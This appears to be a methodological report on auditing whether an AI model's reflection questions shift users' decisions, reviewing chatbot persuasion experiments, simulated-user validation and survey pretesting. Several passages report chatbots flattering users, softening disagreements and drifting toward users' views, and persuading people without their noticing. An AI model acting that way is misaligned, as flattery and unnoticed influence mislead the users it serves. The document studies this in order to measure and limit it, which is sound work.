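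The backfire, or hardening, that the researchers report is weaker than the terms suggest. They identified it by comparing what people wrote before and after the chat. They counted 32 of the 62 liberals who talked with the "increase" chatbot as hardened, and the same number kept their rating unchanged. Only 7 (11 percent) lowered their rating, compared with 13 percent of the liberals who talked with the neutral chatbot. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their rating after talking with the "decrease" chatbot, and 9 of 35 did so after the neutral one. The hardening is mostly in the reasons people gave, so it would do little to offset other people's shifts in the average rating.

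### Conversations without an instruction to persuade

In the voice experiment, Frantzi and colleagues gave two of the three versions of GPT-4o a position on feminism to maintain, but told none of them to persuade anyone. People talked with the chatbot for about ten minutes and rated their view before and after, from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Compared with people who had only recorded their own views, those who talked with the version without a position moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough". The "not far enough" version moved people 0.96 points in that direction, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points the other way.

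Since the control group also put their views into words, the shifts must come from something the chatbot contributed, but the study can't show that its questions were responsible. Even the version without a position introduced new facts or examples in 73 percent of its conversations, and it nearly always praised users and rephrased what they had said. The experiment also covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and nobody asked participants for their views again later.

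People were poor judges of this influence. They found the three versions about equally persuasive, although one had shifted their views more than twice as far as the others. They found the chatbot more persuasive when it flattered them and softened its disagreements, but their views hadn't shifted any further.

Tone may affect confidence more than opinion. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of four versions of the same model. The versions ranged from one that put accuracy first to one that agreed with almost everything. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, but people who talked with the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked with the default version. With only about 50 people per version and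 no group without a chat, the study can't rule out a moderate effect on opinions.

### Does chatting reinforce a first leaning?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether chatting with an AI pushes people further in the direction they already lean, as wording A did to everyone in the invented example. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to divide money between savings and shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without a chat or talked for a few minutes with a chatbot designed to behave like ordinary consumer assistants. For some decisions, the researchers told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

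About 62 percent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the side the user was leaning toward, but the chat still moved people back toward the middle. Without a chat, people who had leaned in opposite directions made final choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chat reduced this gap by 0.22. The more flattering chatbot had no significant effect. Of the experts the researchers had surveyed, 82 percent had expected the chats to push people further apart.

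The effect probably arose because the chatbot mentioned things people had overlooked. Participants made smaller errors on problems with a correct answer and were more certain of their decisions. Longer deliberation doesn't seem to be the reason, since the effect was no larger on tasks that took people longer.

The chat moved people on one side down by 0.11 standard deviations and people on the other side up by 0.10, so the shifts would mostly cancel out in an average.

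It is less clear whether a reflection question would have the same effect. The chatbot supplied considerations from both sides, while a user who gets wording A has to think of the costs herself and may think mainly of those she already had in mind. In the policy experiment, people who wrote alone had slightly more extreme positions, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. An auditor could test the explanation by adding an arm in which the assistant asks wording A and then mentions one consideration on each side.

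### How far deliberate persuasion goes

Experiments in which a chatbot tries to persuade people give a rough upper range for how far a reflection question might shift their views. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three studies, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would have moved people 15.9 points.

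They also compared conversation with a 200-word persuasive message. The effect of conversation was 2.9 points (41 percent) larger with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52 percent) larger with GPT-4.5. This implies that the message alone had an effect of about 7 points, so most of the persuasion didn't require a dialogue. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

The results suggest that persuasion came largely from information. The most persuasive of eight prompting strategies told the model to use facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Prompts based on deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask voters about their own experiences and listen without judging, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Reflection questions contain few facts, which is a reason to expect smaller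 average shifts from them. They could still strongly affect particular users, for instance by reminding someone of a problem she had been avoiding.

In Jiang's debates, a chatbot argued against each person's view, but opinions changed little more than in a control group, whose members read a prepared statement against their own view and could search the web. The study had 266 participants and used 50 topics. On a five-point scale, ratings changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group and 0.87 after the debate, counting changes in either direction. When the chatbot also knew personal details about the user, the average was 0.93. Neither increase over the control group was statistically significant. The chatbot's own position moved about 1.2 points toward the user's.

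That movement matters in tests of whole conversations. A chatbot that starts out disagreeing may partly agree after a few turns, so users in the same arm get quite different treatment. Participants noticed the chatbot moving toward their views but greatly underestimated how far it had moved.

### Why the results disagree

The measured effect of a chatbot conversation depends a good deal on the control condition. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o had an effect of roughly 10 points compared with a control group that saw no persuasion, and about 3 points compared with one that saw a persuasive text. Jiang and colleagues, whose control group was much like the second one, found a difference of 0.12 points on a five-point scale. That is also about 3 points out of 100, but it counts changes in both directions, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. The 95 percent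 interval for Jiang and colleagues' result runs from about −5 to 12 points out of 100, so their experiment was too small to show whether debating with the chatbot had a large effect, a small one or none.

*Search or Chat?* (2026) compares a chatbot with a search engine as a way of learning about debated topics. Similar proportions of people in both groups kept, strengthened, weakened or reversed their opinions, and 66 percent of the chatbot users kept theirs unchanged. This is evidence that chatbots influence people about as much as search engines do, but it doesn't show whether either influences them at all. A control group like Hewitt and colleagues', whose members chatted about travel, would help to answer that.

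The share of people who changed their minds is harder to compare across studies, because it depends on how finely the scale divides opinions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59 percent of people changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always disagreed, 33 percent after one that reinforced their view and 31 percent after a balanced one. The study had 83 participants and no group without a chatbot. Some of the 31 percent would probably have changed their answer without any chat, as some of the video group did in the policy experiment.

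Topics also matter, though not always predictably. In the British experiments, people who disagreed with the model at the start moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chats brought people's views closer together, while the ratings in DeliberationBench spread out slightly. Political topics may not explain this difference, because Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, and the spread in DeliberationBench may have been chance.

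None of these experiments involved a decision as serious as resigning. Most of the tasks in the experiment on first leanings paid real money, but only a few dollars, and the other studies asked mainly for opinions. A user who has spent months thinking about her job may be harder to sway than someone rating a policy for the first time. She may also keep thinking about the question long after the chat ends. The existing results don't show which effect is stronger.

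### What size of shift to plan for

The table converts the main results to a scale from 0 to 100, by dividing each shift by the length of its original scale.

| Experiment | What people got | Compared with | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy experiment by Li and colleagues | Chatbot asking reflection questions | Unrelated video | 3, in either direction |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Chatbot with no assigned position | Recording one's own views | 4 |
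| Frantzi and colleagues | Chatbot with an assigned position | Recording one's own views | 4 or 10, depending on the position |
| *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* | Chatbot arguing for more defense spending | Neutral chatbot | 6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Debate with an opposing chatbot | Opposing statement and web search | 3, in either direction (not significant) |
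| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation meant to persuade | No persuasive conversation | 9 |

If a whole conversation with no instruction to persuade moves people about 4 points, a single question will probably move them less, perhaps 1 or 2 points on average. This is a guess, but it suggests the 3-point margin in the job example is generous, because a question could have most of the effect of a ten-minute conversation and still pass. Detecting a 1-point gap takes thousands of users per arm even with an earlier rating, so a developer with many users can realistically test for it, but most outside auditors can't.

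In the control group of the voice experiment, the correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.94, higher than the 0.8 assumed for the job experiment. With a correlation that high, adjusting for the first rating would cut the required sample to about an eighth instead of about a third. But people's views on feminism are probably more settled than those of someone wondering whether to resign, whose rating may change from one hour to the next. A small pilot with no reflection question would show how stable those ratings are.

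Other evidence suggests that the test would need more users. If 40 percent of a 3-point gap remained after a month, as in the British experiments, the gap would be 1.2 points, and detecting it would take about six times as many users. Effects that depend on a user's first leaning are also likely to be much smaller than the 30-point difference in the invented example. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the narrowing that Conlon and Schwardmann found would be about 5 points, and detecting it would take about 1,340 users per arm without an earlier rating.

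The sizes in the table will also go out of date. In the same study, two releases of GPT-4o seven months apart moved people 8.6 and 11.8 points. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o or models of about the same age, and newer ones may be more persuasive. The auditor should therefore use the table to choose a sample size, then test the assistant's current version to measure its actual effect.

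## Using simulated users and checking them against real ones

Detecting a 1-point gap between two wordings takes thousands of real users per arm, and each new version of the assistant needs a new test. A *simulated user*, a language model prompted or trained to respond as a human user would, costs far less and doesn't need a real decision to make.

In an audit, simulated users might predict how people would answer a question, hold a realistic conversation with the assistant, or change their minds as people would. Success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another. To test whether wording A ("What would staying another year cost you?") shifts users' conclusions, the auditor needs simulated users who change their minds as people do, and the evidence for that ability is the weakest of the three.

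### Predicting answers

A model may have been trained on the results of a published survey, so it can seem to predict answers it has only memorized. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* avoids this problem because the researchers registered their predictions before anyone had answered the questions. They built one simulated respondent for each of 1,271 people in the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, giving GPT-4.1 the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. In July 2026 they registered predictions for 22 questions that were new that year, which 1,161 residents then answered.

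The researchers ranked the questions by average answer, and the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Rankings from two simple statistical forecasts based on the 2025 answers correlated at 0.22 and 0.19. Some individual predictions were still far off. The simulated answers implied that 64 percent of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, but the real figure was 37.5 percent.

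The simulation was much worse at predicting which questions people would disagree about. The simulated and human rankings of questions by answer variance correlated at only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Chance in the human data can't explain this, because rankings from two random halves of the real respondents correlated at 0.92. The simulated respondents also agreed with one another too much, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for people. So a simulation can match people's average answer and still miss the spread, which an auditor needs to see whether a question pushes users apart.

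Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) are more negative in the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* They conclude that "digital twins", simulated respondents modeled on particular people, estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), they find that the twins exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

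The Baltimore and Pew results can both be right, because a ranking can be fairly accurate even when the figures behind it have large errors. In Baltimore, the simulation ranked questions fairly well by how much Black and white residents would differ (0.68), but it predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for a much shorter time than white residents, when they actually kept them open slightly longer.

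Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, offer an explanation for this mixture of success and failure. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with that person's. The correlation was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The simulated answers were close to what a typical person with that profile would say. Profiles accounted for 19 percent of the variation in real people's answers, but about 70 percent in the simulated ones. Running the model again for the same profile hardly helped, because the variation between runs was only 12 percent as large as the variation among real people that profiles leave unexplained.

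This is a serious limitation for reflection questions, which often work by reminding someone of a detail of her own life. Asked about the downsides of staying in a job, a simulated user with a long commute will probably mention the commute, while a real user with the same profile might be thinking of a friend at the next desk.

### Holding a conversation

To test a whole conversation, the auditor needs simulated users that write several messages and react to what the assistant says. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The simulators and the people all dealt with the same AI agent. The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people, combining the style and content of its messages,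 its reactions to errors, how often the agent succeeded with it, and how it rated the agent afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

The simulators were too cooperative and too much alike. They gave all their information at the start, showed little genuine uncertainty, and quietly changed course after the agent made a mistake, where a person might have complained. They also rated the agent too kindly. Generally more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

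These habits would distort an audit. A cooperative simulated user may accept the premise of "What's really keeping you there?" when a real user would object to it. If a simulated user lists every reason for and against resigning in the first message, the assistant's question has little chance of prompting new ones.

Results can also depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the same agent and changed only the simulated customer's model. The agent's success rate was 67 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 76 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also had people from four countries do a sample of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31 percent of Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded with 39 percent of them.

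The typical mismatch was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An auditor who checked a simulator only against the first group would overestimate how well it represents the second.

One remedy is to train the simulator on messages from real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants with different simulators, then asked 283 people to compare the assistants. The assistant trained with a role-playing model won only 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained version, while the one trained with a simulator that had itself been trained on real messages won 58 percent.

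But in the customer-service comparison, the four simulators specially trained to imitate users scored between 47 and 67, below the best ordinary models. The two studies measured different things, and most of the specially trained models in the customer-service test were small. The auditor should therefore test any simulator, whatever its training, on conversations like the ones in the audit.

A simulator with these faults can still send the assistant varied messages to help the auditor collect a sample of the assistant's questions, or test an experiment's software before real users arrive. Mistakes in these tasks may waste time or leave a gap in the sample, but they don't enter the estimate of how much users' conclusions shift.

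### Changing its mind

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that change their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models each played the poster and judged, one reply at a time, whether the reply had changed their view.

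The models' agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. The best model, GPT-5.5, correctly judged about 59 percent of the replies, compared with 50 percent by chance. The task is hard, and another person might not have done much better. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so they seem to share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's.

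The models also erred in different directions. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62 percent of the replies that had persuaded the poster, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75 percent of those that hadn't. An auditor could therefore find a small shift with one and a large shift with the other for the same question. All eight models also became more resistant when instructed to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer.

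People were more likely to change their minds after a reply that introduced something new, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. If that carries over to chat, simulated users will underreact to reflection questions, which are meant to raise things the user has overlooked.

### Following a change of mind turn by turn

Most persuasion experiments ask people for their opinion only before and after a conversation, which doesn't show when it changed. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the other side, and people rated the statement again after each of its messages.

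The researchers sorted 84 of these sequences into two groups. The 44 people in one group moved an average of only 4 points in the direction GPT-5 was arguing for. The 40 people in the other moved an average of 44 points, mostly early in the chat, and then partly drifted back. The overall average of about 23 points is not typical of either group.

Some participants, 106 in all, discussed a decision of their own, such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." Their views shifted significantly more than those of people who had chatted about an unrelated topic, though the researchers caution that they recruited some groups at different times. GPT-5 was trying to persuade participants, so the result doesn't show what a reflection question would do, but it does show that a chatbot can shift people's views on personal decisions such as whether to change jobs.

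The researchers used the human data to judge simulated users. A plain simulator, in which a language model plays a person with a given starting opinion, was too easy to persuade. When they replaced GPT-5 with a program that only repeated that the statement was true, or that it was false, the plain simulator moved 7.6 points further on average than it had in response to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, its rating stayed at 3 with GPT-5 but went from 3 to 92 with the program.

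The alternative they built keeps a separate record of what the simulated person believes. The record is a *Bayesian network*, a set of beliefs that each have a probability, with links that determine how a change in one affects the others. In the job example, the main belief might be "I should leave this job", with links to "I am underpaid", "I could find something better" and "I would miss my colleagues". After each message from the chatbot, the simulator goes through three steps:

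1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. For each claim, it records which beliefs the claim concerns, how relevant it is to them, whether it supports the chatbot's side, and how far it appeals to logic, emotion or authority.
2. A mathematical rule raises or lowers the probabilities. Relevant claims count for more, and so do the kinds of appeal that this simulated person finds convincing. The main belief changes along with the beliefs linked to it.
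3. A language model writes the person's reply to fit the updated beliefs.

A rule updates the beliefs, so the model can't change them just by writing a polite reply. This table compares the belief network with the plain simulator and with a second plain version that was given the network's structure but didn't use the update rule. All figures except those in the first row are in points out of 100.

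| Test | Belief network | Plain simulator | Plain simulator shown the network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How human the conversation and ratings looked to a language model (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Extra movement when the chatbot only repeated its position | −6.9 | 7.6 | 9.8 | – |
| Difference between arguing for and against the same statement | 7.7 | 15.4 | 23.6 | – |
| Error in predicting the beliefs of other people who started with similar views | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.1 |

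The impressive result in the first row depends on a judge that was itself a language model. The last row compares the simulators with what people actually believed, and the belief network is barely ahead. That test used a single statement and 76 people, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot. The finding that plain simulators respond to mere repetition is better supported. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, the program that repeated itself came first with one plain simulator, second with the other, and last with the belief network. An auditor comparing several wordings could likewise get a different winner from each simulator.

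The method is also harder to apply to reflection questions, because the belief network learns from the chatbot's claims and wording A makes hardly any. It presupposes that staying has a downside, but most of its influence would come from what the user remembers and writes in reply. An auditor could adapt the method by having the simulated user answer the question, splitting that answer into claims, and updating the beliefs from those. The starting beliefs would have to come from real users, since the model would otherwise supply typical ones. Every new topic would also need its own network, which Moore and colleagues concede may be impractical on a large scale.

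The rating after every message is easier to borrow, because it also works with real users. If a user's rating goes from 50 to 52 after she answers wording A and then to 61 after a one-sided follow-up, the follow-up is worth examining. Because repeated rating can itself change the answers, it is safer to have a random half of the users in each arm rate after every message and the other half rate only at the end. The main estimate then comes from the users who rated only at the end, and the other users' ratings show when the shift occurred.

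### Reproducing the effect of a wording

A simulator that is wrong about individuals could still be right about the average gap between wordings, if its errors cancel out. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence from experiments. In the largest comparison, of 156 studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. In two large comparisons, simulated and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, and the simulated effects were too large.

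Suppose an auditor has 100 wording pairs, of which 20 shift conclusions, and uses a model with both of those rates. The model flags 16 of the 20 pairs that shift conclusions and 66 of the 80 that don't. Only 16 of the 82 flagged pairs, about 20 percent, shift conclusions, which is no better than choosing pairs at random. Not every model will do this badly, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Still, the auditor should rank pairs by the size of the simulated gap and ignore whether it is statistically significant, since any gap becomes significant with enough simulated users.

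The size of simulated effects isn't fully reliable either. Hoq and Weninger (2026, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*) repeated a survey experiment about how accurate people judge information to be, using language models in place of people. The models reproduced several effects in the right direction, but how large the effects were, and for whom, depended on the model.

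Models can also react to changes in wording differently from people. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models react to changes in survey wording that don't affect people, and that they lack human tendencies such as agreeing with whatever a question suggests. In an experiment described in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), Schröder and colleagues slightly reworded moral scenarios so that their meaning changed. People changed their judgments, but the models gave nearly the same ratings as before. A simulated audit might therefore find different answers to "What would you miss most?" and "What would you miss the most?" but no difference between two questions that lead people to different conclusions.

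### Why more simulated users don't remove the error

The error in a simulated gap has two parts. One comes from chance and shrinks as the auditor adds simulated users. The other is the *bias*, the difference between the gap that an unlimited number of simulated users would show and the gap among real users. If $b$ is the bias, $s$ the standard deviation of the simulated ratings and $N$ the number of simulated users per arm, the average squared error is

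$$b^2 + \frac{2s^2}{N}$$

Only the second term depends on $N$. Suppose the true gap between wordings A and B is 5 points, the simulator exaggerates it to 16, and $s$ is 15. The 95 percent interval runs from about 12 to 20 with 100 simulated users per arm, and from 15.6 to 16.4 with 10,000. Adding simulated users therefore makes the auditor more certain of an estimate that is 11 points too high.

If the simulator makes the same error for both wordings, the error cancels out of the gap between them. For example, rating everyone 10 points too likely to resign would leave the gap unchanged. Errors that differ between A and B do distort the gap, for instance when the model responds to a hint in A more readily than people do.

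*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, shows this in practice. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A random sample of a few dozen people would have about that much error on a yes/no question. Their company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, but the result agrees with the arithmetic above.

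*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) gives a method for choosing the number of simulated answers so that the reported uncertainty accounts for how far the model and real people disagree. For yes/no questions, that number can also be read as how many real respondents the model is equivalent to. The method requires human answers to compare with the model's, so the auditor still needs real users.

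### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

The auditor can measure the simulator's error with a few real users, then subtract that error from the results of a large simulation. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains how it works for surveys.

In the job experiment, the auditor needs a brief profile of each real user, collected before the chat, such as her age, her occupation and how long she has been thinking of leaving. The simulator predicts her final rating from the profile and the wording she got. It also predicts ratings for a much larger number of profiles from the same kinds of people, who never take part in the experiment. The estimate for one arm is

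$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{f}_{\text{extra}} + \left(\bar{Y} - \bar{f}_{\text{real}}\right)$$

where $\bar{f}_{\text{extra}}$ is the average simulated rating for the extra profiles, $\bar{Y}$ is the average of the real users' own ratings, and $\bar{f}_{\text{real}}$ is the average simulated rating for the real users' profiles. The second term, in brackets, is the average human-minus-simulated error.

Here is an invented example with 500 real users per arm.

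| | Wording A | Wording B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average simulated rating, 10,000 extra profiles | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Average simulated rating, profiles of the real users | 65 | 51 | 14 |
| Average rating the real users gave | 57 | 53 | 4 |
| Average error (real minus simulated) | −8 | 2 | −10 |
| Corrected estimate | 58 | 52 | 6 |

The simulator rates users 8 points too high after wording A and 2 points too low after wording B. The correction removes both errors, whatever caused them. The simulation then contributes only information about who happened to take part. The simulator rated the profiles of the real users in arm A 1 point lower than those of the larger pool, so the method raises the arm A average from 57 to 58.

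The correction works only if the extra profiles describe the same population as the real users. If the auditor makes up 10,000 profiles and too many of them are unhappy at work, the first term is too high and nothing cancels the error. A developer could use profiles of other users who had mentioned resigning and had agreed to this use of their data. An outside auditor might not have access to such profiles.

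The simple formula can also make the estimate less precise. Suppose real ratings have a standard deviation of 25, simulated ones 15, and the two correlate at 0.3. The errors then vary as much as the real ratings, so the simulation doesn't improve precision. If the simulated ratings varied as much as the real ones, the errors would vary more than the real ratings, and using the formula with 500 real users would be only as precise as using 357 real users without simulation.

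To avoid this, the auditor multiplies every simulated rating by a weight, $\lambda$, in both terms:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \lambda \bar{f}_{\text{extra}} + \left(\bar{Y} - \lambda \bar{f}_{\text{real}}\right)$$

The best weight is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 0.3 × 25/15 = 0.5. This weight changes the estimates in the example to 57.5 and 52.5, a gap of 5. If the simulated ratings contain no information about the real ones, the best weight is zero, and the estimate is the real users' average.

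With the best weight and an unlimited number of extra profiles, $n$ real users are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between real and simulated ratings.

| Correlation | What 500 real users are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 980 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 |

Because the correlation is squared, a weak one adds almost nothing. For the two models that Suchecki and Florès tested, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28, a sample of 500 people would be equivalent to one of about 540. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. Conventional statistical models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size by 7 to 12 percent, and language models increased it by less.

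Asking the same users for a rating before the chat often helps more than any simulation. At the correlation of 0.8 assumed for the job experiment, 500 users with a first rating give as precise an estimate as 1,389 without one. Simulated ratings then help only if they predict something that the first rating doesn't. If they correlate at 0.2 with the variation it leaves unexplained, they improve precision by about 4 percent, which would cut the users per arm needed to detect a 3-point gap from 390 to about 375. Simulation is therefore most useful when the auditor can't ask for a rating beforehand, such as when the topic is sensitive.

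The auditor may also have too few real users to test every wording pair. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) covers how to divide a fixed number of human answers among several questions before collecting any. If the questions are equally important and their answers cost the same, the best division is proportional to the spread of the simulator's errors on each question. For example, if the errors vary twice as much for questions about relationships as for questions about jobs, the relationship questions should get twice as many real users.

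### A validation routine

A simulator should first predict results that are already known for real users but that the model can't have seen. The auditor checks whether it predicts the difference in answers between wordings, because a simulator can match average answers and still miss that difference. In this invented example, each simulator rates users after wordings A and B.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Gap |
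|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 57 | 52 | 5 |
| Simulator 1 | 56 | 55 | 1 |
| Simulator 2 | 72 | 67 | 5 |

Simulator 1 is within 3 points of the real averages, and simulator 2 is 15 points too high. But simulator 2 gets the gap right, so it is the better choice for an audit of shifts. The check could go like this:

1. Collect 20 or more pairs of wordings with known human results. The pairs should resemble the questions in the audit and include several with no gap among real users, since models tend to find effects that people don't show.
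2. Keep out anything the model may have read about. The forbid/allow experiment is useless as a test, because it appears in textbooks. A developer can use its own unpublished experiments. An outside auditor can follow the Baltimore researchers by registering the simulator's predictions first and collecting the human answers afterwards.
3. Fix the model, the prompt and the number of runs before looking at the human results, because the best of many attempts owes part of its score to luck.
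4. Compare each simulated gap with the human one, checking its direction and size, and whether the simulator finds gaps where people show none.
5. Have the assistant ask the simulated users an irrelevant question, such as what they had for lunch, or simply repeat one opinion. If their ratings move about as much as they do after wording A, the simulator is reacting to being talked to.

The human gaps are uncertain because, with 400 real users per arm, chance alone typically moves a gap by 1.8 points. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points, even a perfect simulator would correlate at only about 0.86 with the measured ones. The auditor can also compare the simulator with a guess of "no gap" for every pair. If the human gaps average 3 points regardless of direction, that guess is off by 3 points on average. If the simulator's predictions are off by 5, the auditor would do better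 to ignore the simulator.

The auditor should report results separately for users who lean toward leaving and users who lean toward staying, then for groups that simulators have represented badly, such as speakers of different dialects, Black adults and people of different political views. One pair of wordings gives little information about a subgroup, because with 100 people per arm the standard error of the gap is about 3.5 points. Averaging over 20 pairs reduces the typical error in the estimate of the simulator's bias for that subgroup to about 0.8 points, small enough to reveal a consistent tendency to exaggerate or understate the subgroup's shifts.

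A simulator that passes can help choose which wordings to test on people, an approach Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate". It can also supply the predictions for a corrected estimate, where prediction errors reduce precision but don't bias the result. Simulated results alone aren't enough to approve a wording, because the simulator's error on a new pair may be larger than on the 20 pairs in the test. The auditor has to repeat the check whenever the simulator's model changes, because the earlier check tested a different simulator.

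## Combining the methods and reporting the result

Few audits can run every method on every question, and the methods will sometimes give conflicting results. Survey researchers have often compared several pretesting methods on the same questions to see whether they identify the same faults, and have repeatedly found such conflicts.

### How far the survey methods agree

Different pretesting methods usually turn up different problems. In *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods*, Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth (2005) had three American survey organizations evaluate 83 questions about household expenses, transportation and the environment. Each organization used informal expert review, the QAS checklist and cognitive interviews. Researchers using the checklist flagged about 98 percent of the questions. Experts and interviewers each flagged about half, but they often picked different questions, and their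 choices correlated at only 0.27.

Experts and interviews also turned up different problems. Among the 15 worst questions, half of the problems found in interviews concerned unclear content, such as vague terms, compared with 29 percent of those the experts raised. Experts found more faults in sentence structure. The interviews did not show whether a question was hard for an interviewer to read aloud. Behavior coding found many of those interviewer problems in a 1994 experiment by Stanley Presser and Johnny Blair, which Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau summarize in *Evaluating Survey Questions* (2012). Behavior coding also gave the most consistent results when repeated.

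Yan and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 15 questions in five groups of three, where each group asked about the same thing. In two groups they had deliberately written one question worse than the others. Only cognitive interviews identified the bad question in one of these groups, and no method identified it in the other. Questions that gave interviewees more trouble also produced less valid answers (a correlation of −0.56), where validity meant how closely the answers tracked answers to a related question. The experts' ratings showed no such link. But the interviewers barely agreed about which questions caused trouble, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.33.

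Maitland (2015), in *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions*, found nearly the opposite for questions whose answers researchers could check against records. Expert review alone explained 36 percent of the variation in accuracy, cognitive interviews alone 7 percent, and the two together 41 percent. In a separate survey of 88 questions, though, cognitive interviews were the best or joint-best predictor of how often people gave usable answers, asked for clarification or left a question unanswered. Roberts and colleagues summarize three later papers by Maitland and Presser, which found checklists good at spotting difficult tasks but weaker than experts at spotting questions that people misunderstand.

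These results are too mixed to make any single method a safe choice for a survey. The case for combining methods is even stronger for reflection questions, because these studies judged the methods by whether people gave accurate or consistent answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether checklists, interviews or behavior coding predict which wordings shift conclusions. It makes sense to use the cheaper methods to choose and repair wordings, and an experiment to measure the shift.

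### An order of work

Saris (2012), in *Evaluation Procedures for Survey Questions*, sorts evaluation methods by how much data they require, starting with those that need none. This order is sensible for an audit too, because each step narrows what the next, more expensive step has to test. Caspar and colleagues describe a US drug-use survey that followed this pattern when it moved from paper to computer. It began with small laboratory tests, followed by a pilot study, a larger pilot that included an experiment, and finally a comparison with the paper version during real data collection.

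For the job example, the work might look like this. The figures are rough and assume the 3-point margin used so far.

| Step | Amount of work | What sends the auditor back |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the assistant's questions | 400 replies, 100 for each of four situations | Few replies contain a reflection question, so the auditor needs longer conversations |
| Review them with the checklist | About 100 wordings, cut to 6 | The reviewing model misses planted faults, so it needs a new prompt or a replacement |
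| Cognitive interviews | 30 interviews, 5 per wording, then 5 more for each revision | Several people misread a wording, so the developer rewrites it |
| Pilot study and behavior coding | 400 users, half with wording A and half with wording B | Many users ask what the question means, or the assistant often departs from the wording |
| Split-ballot experiment | 1,560 users in four arms, who also rate their position beforehand | The result is inconclusive, or the gap is larger than the margin |
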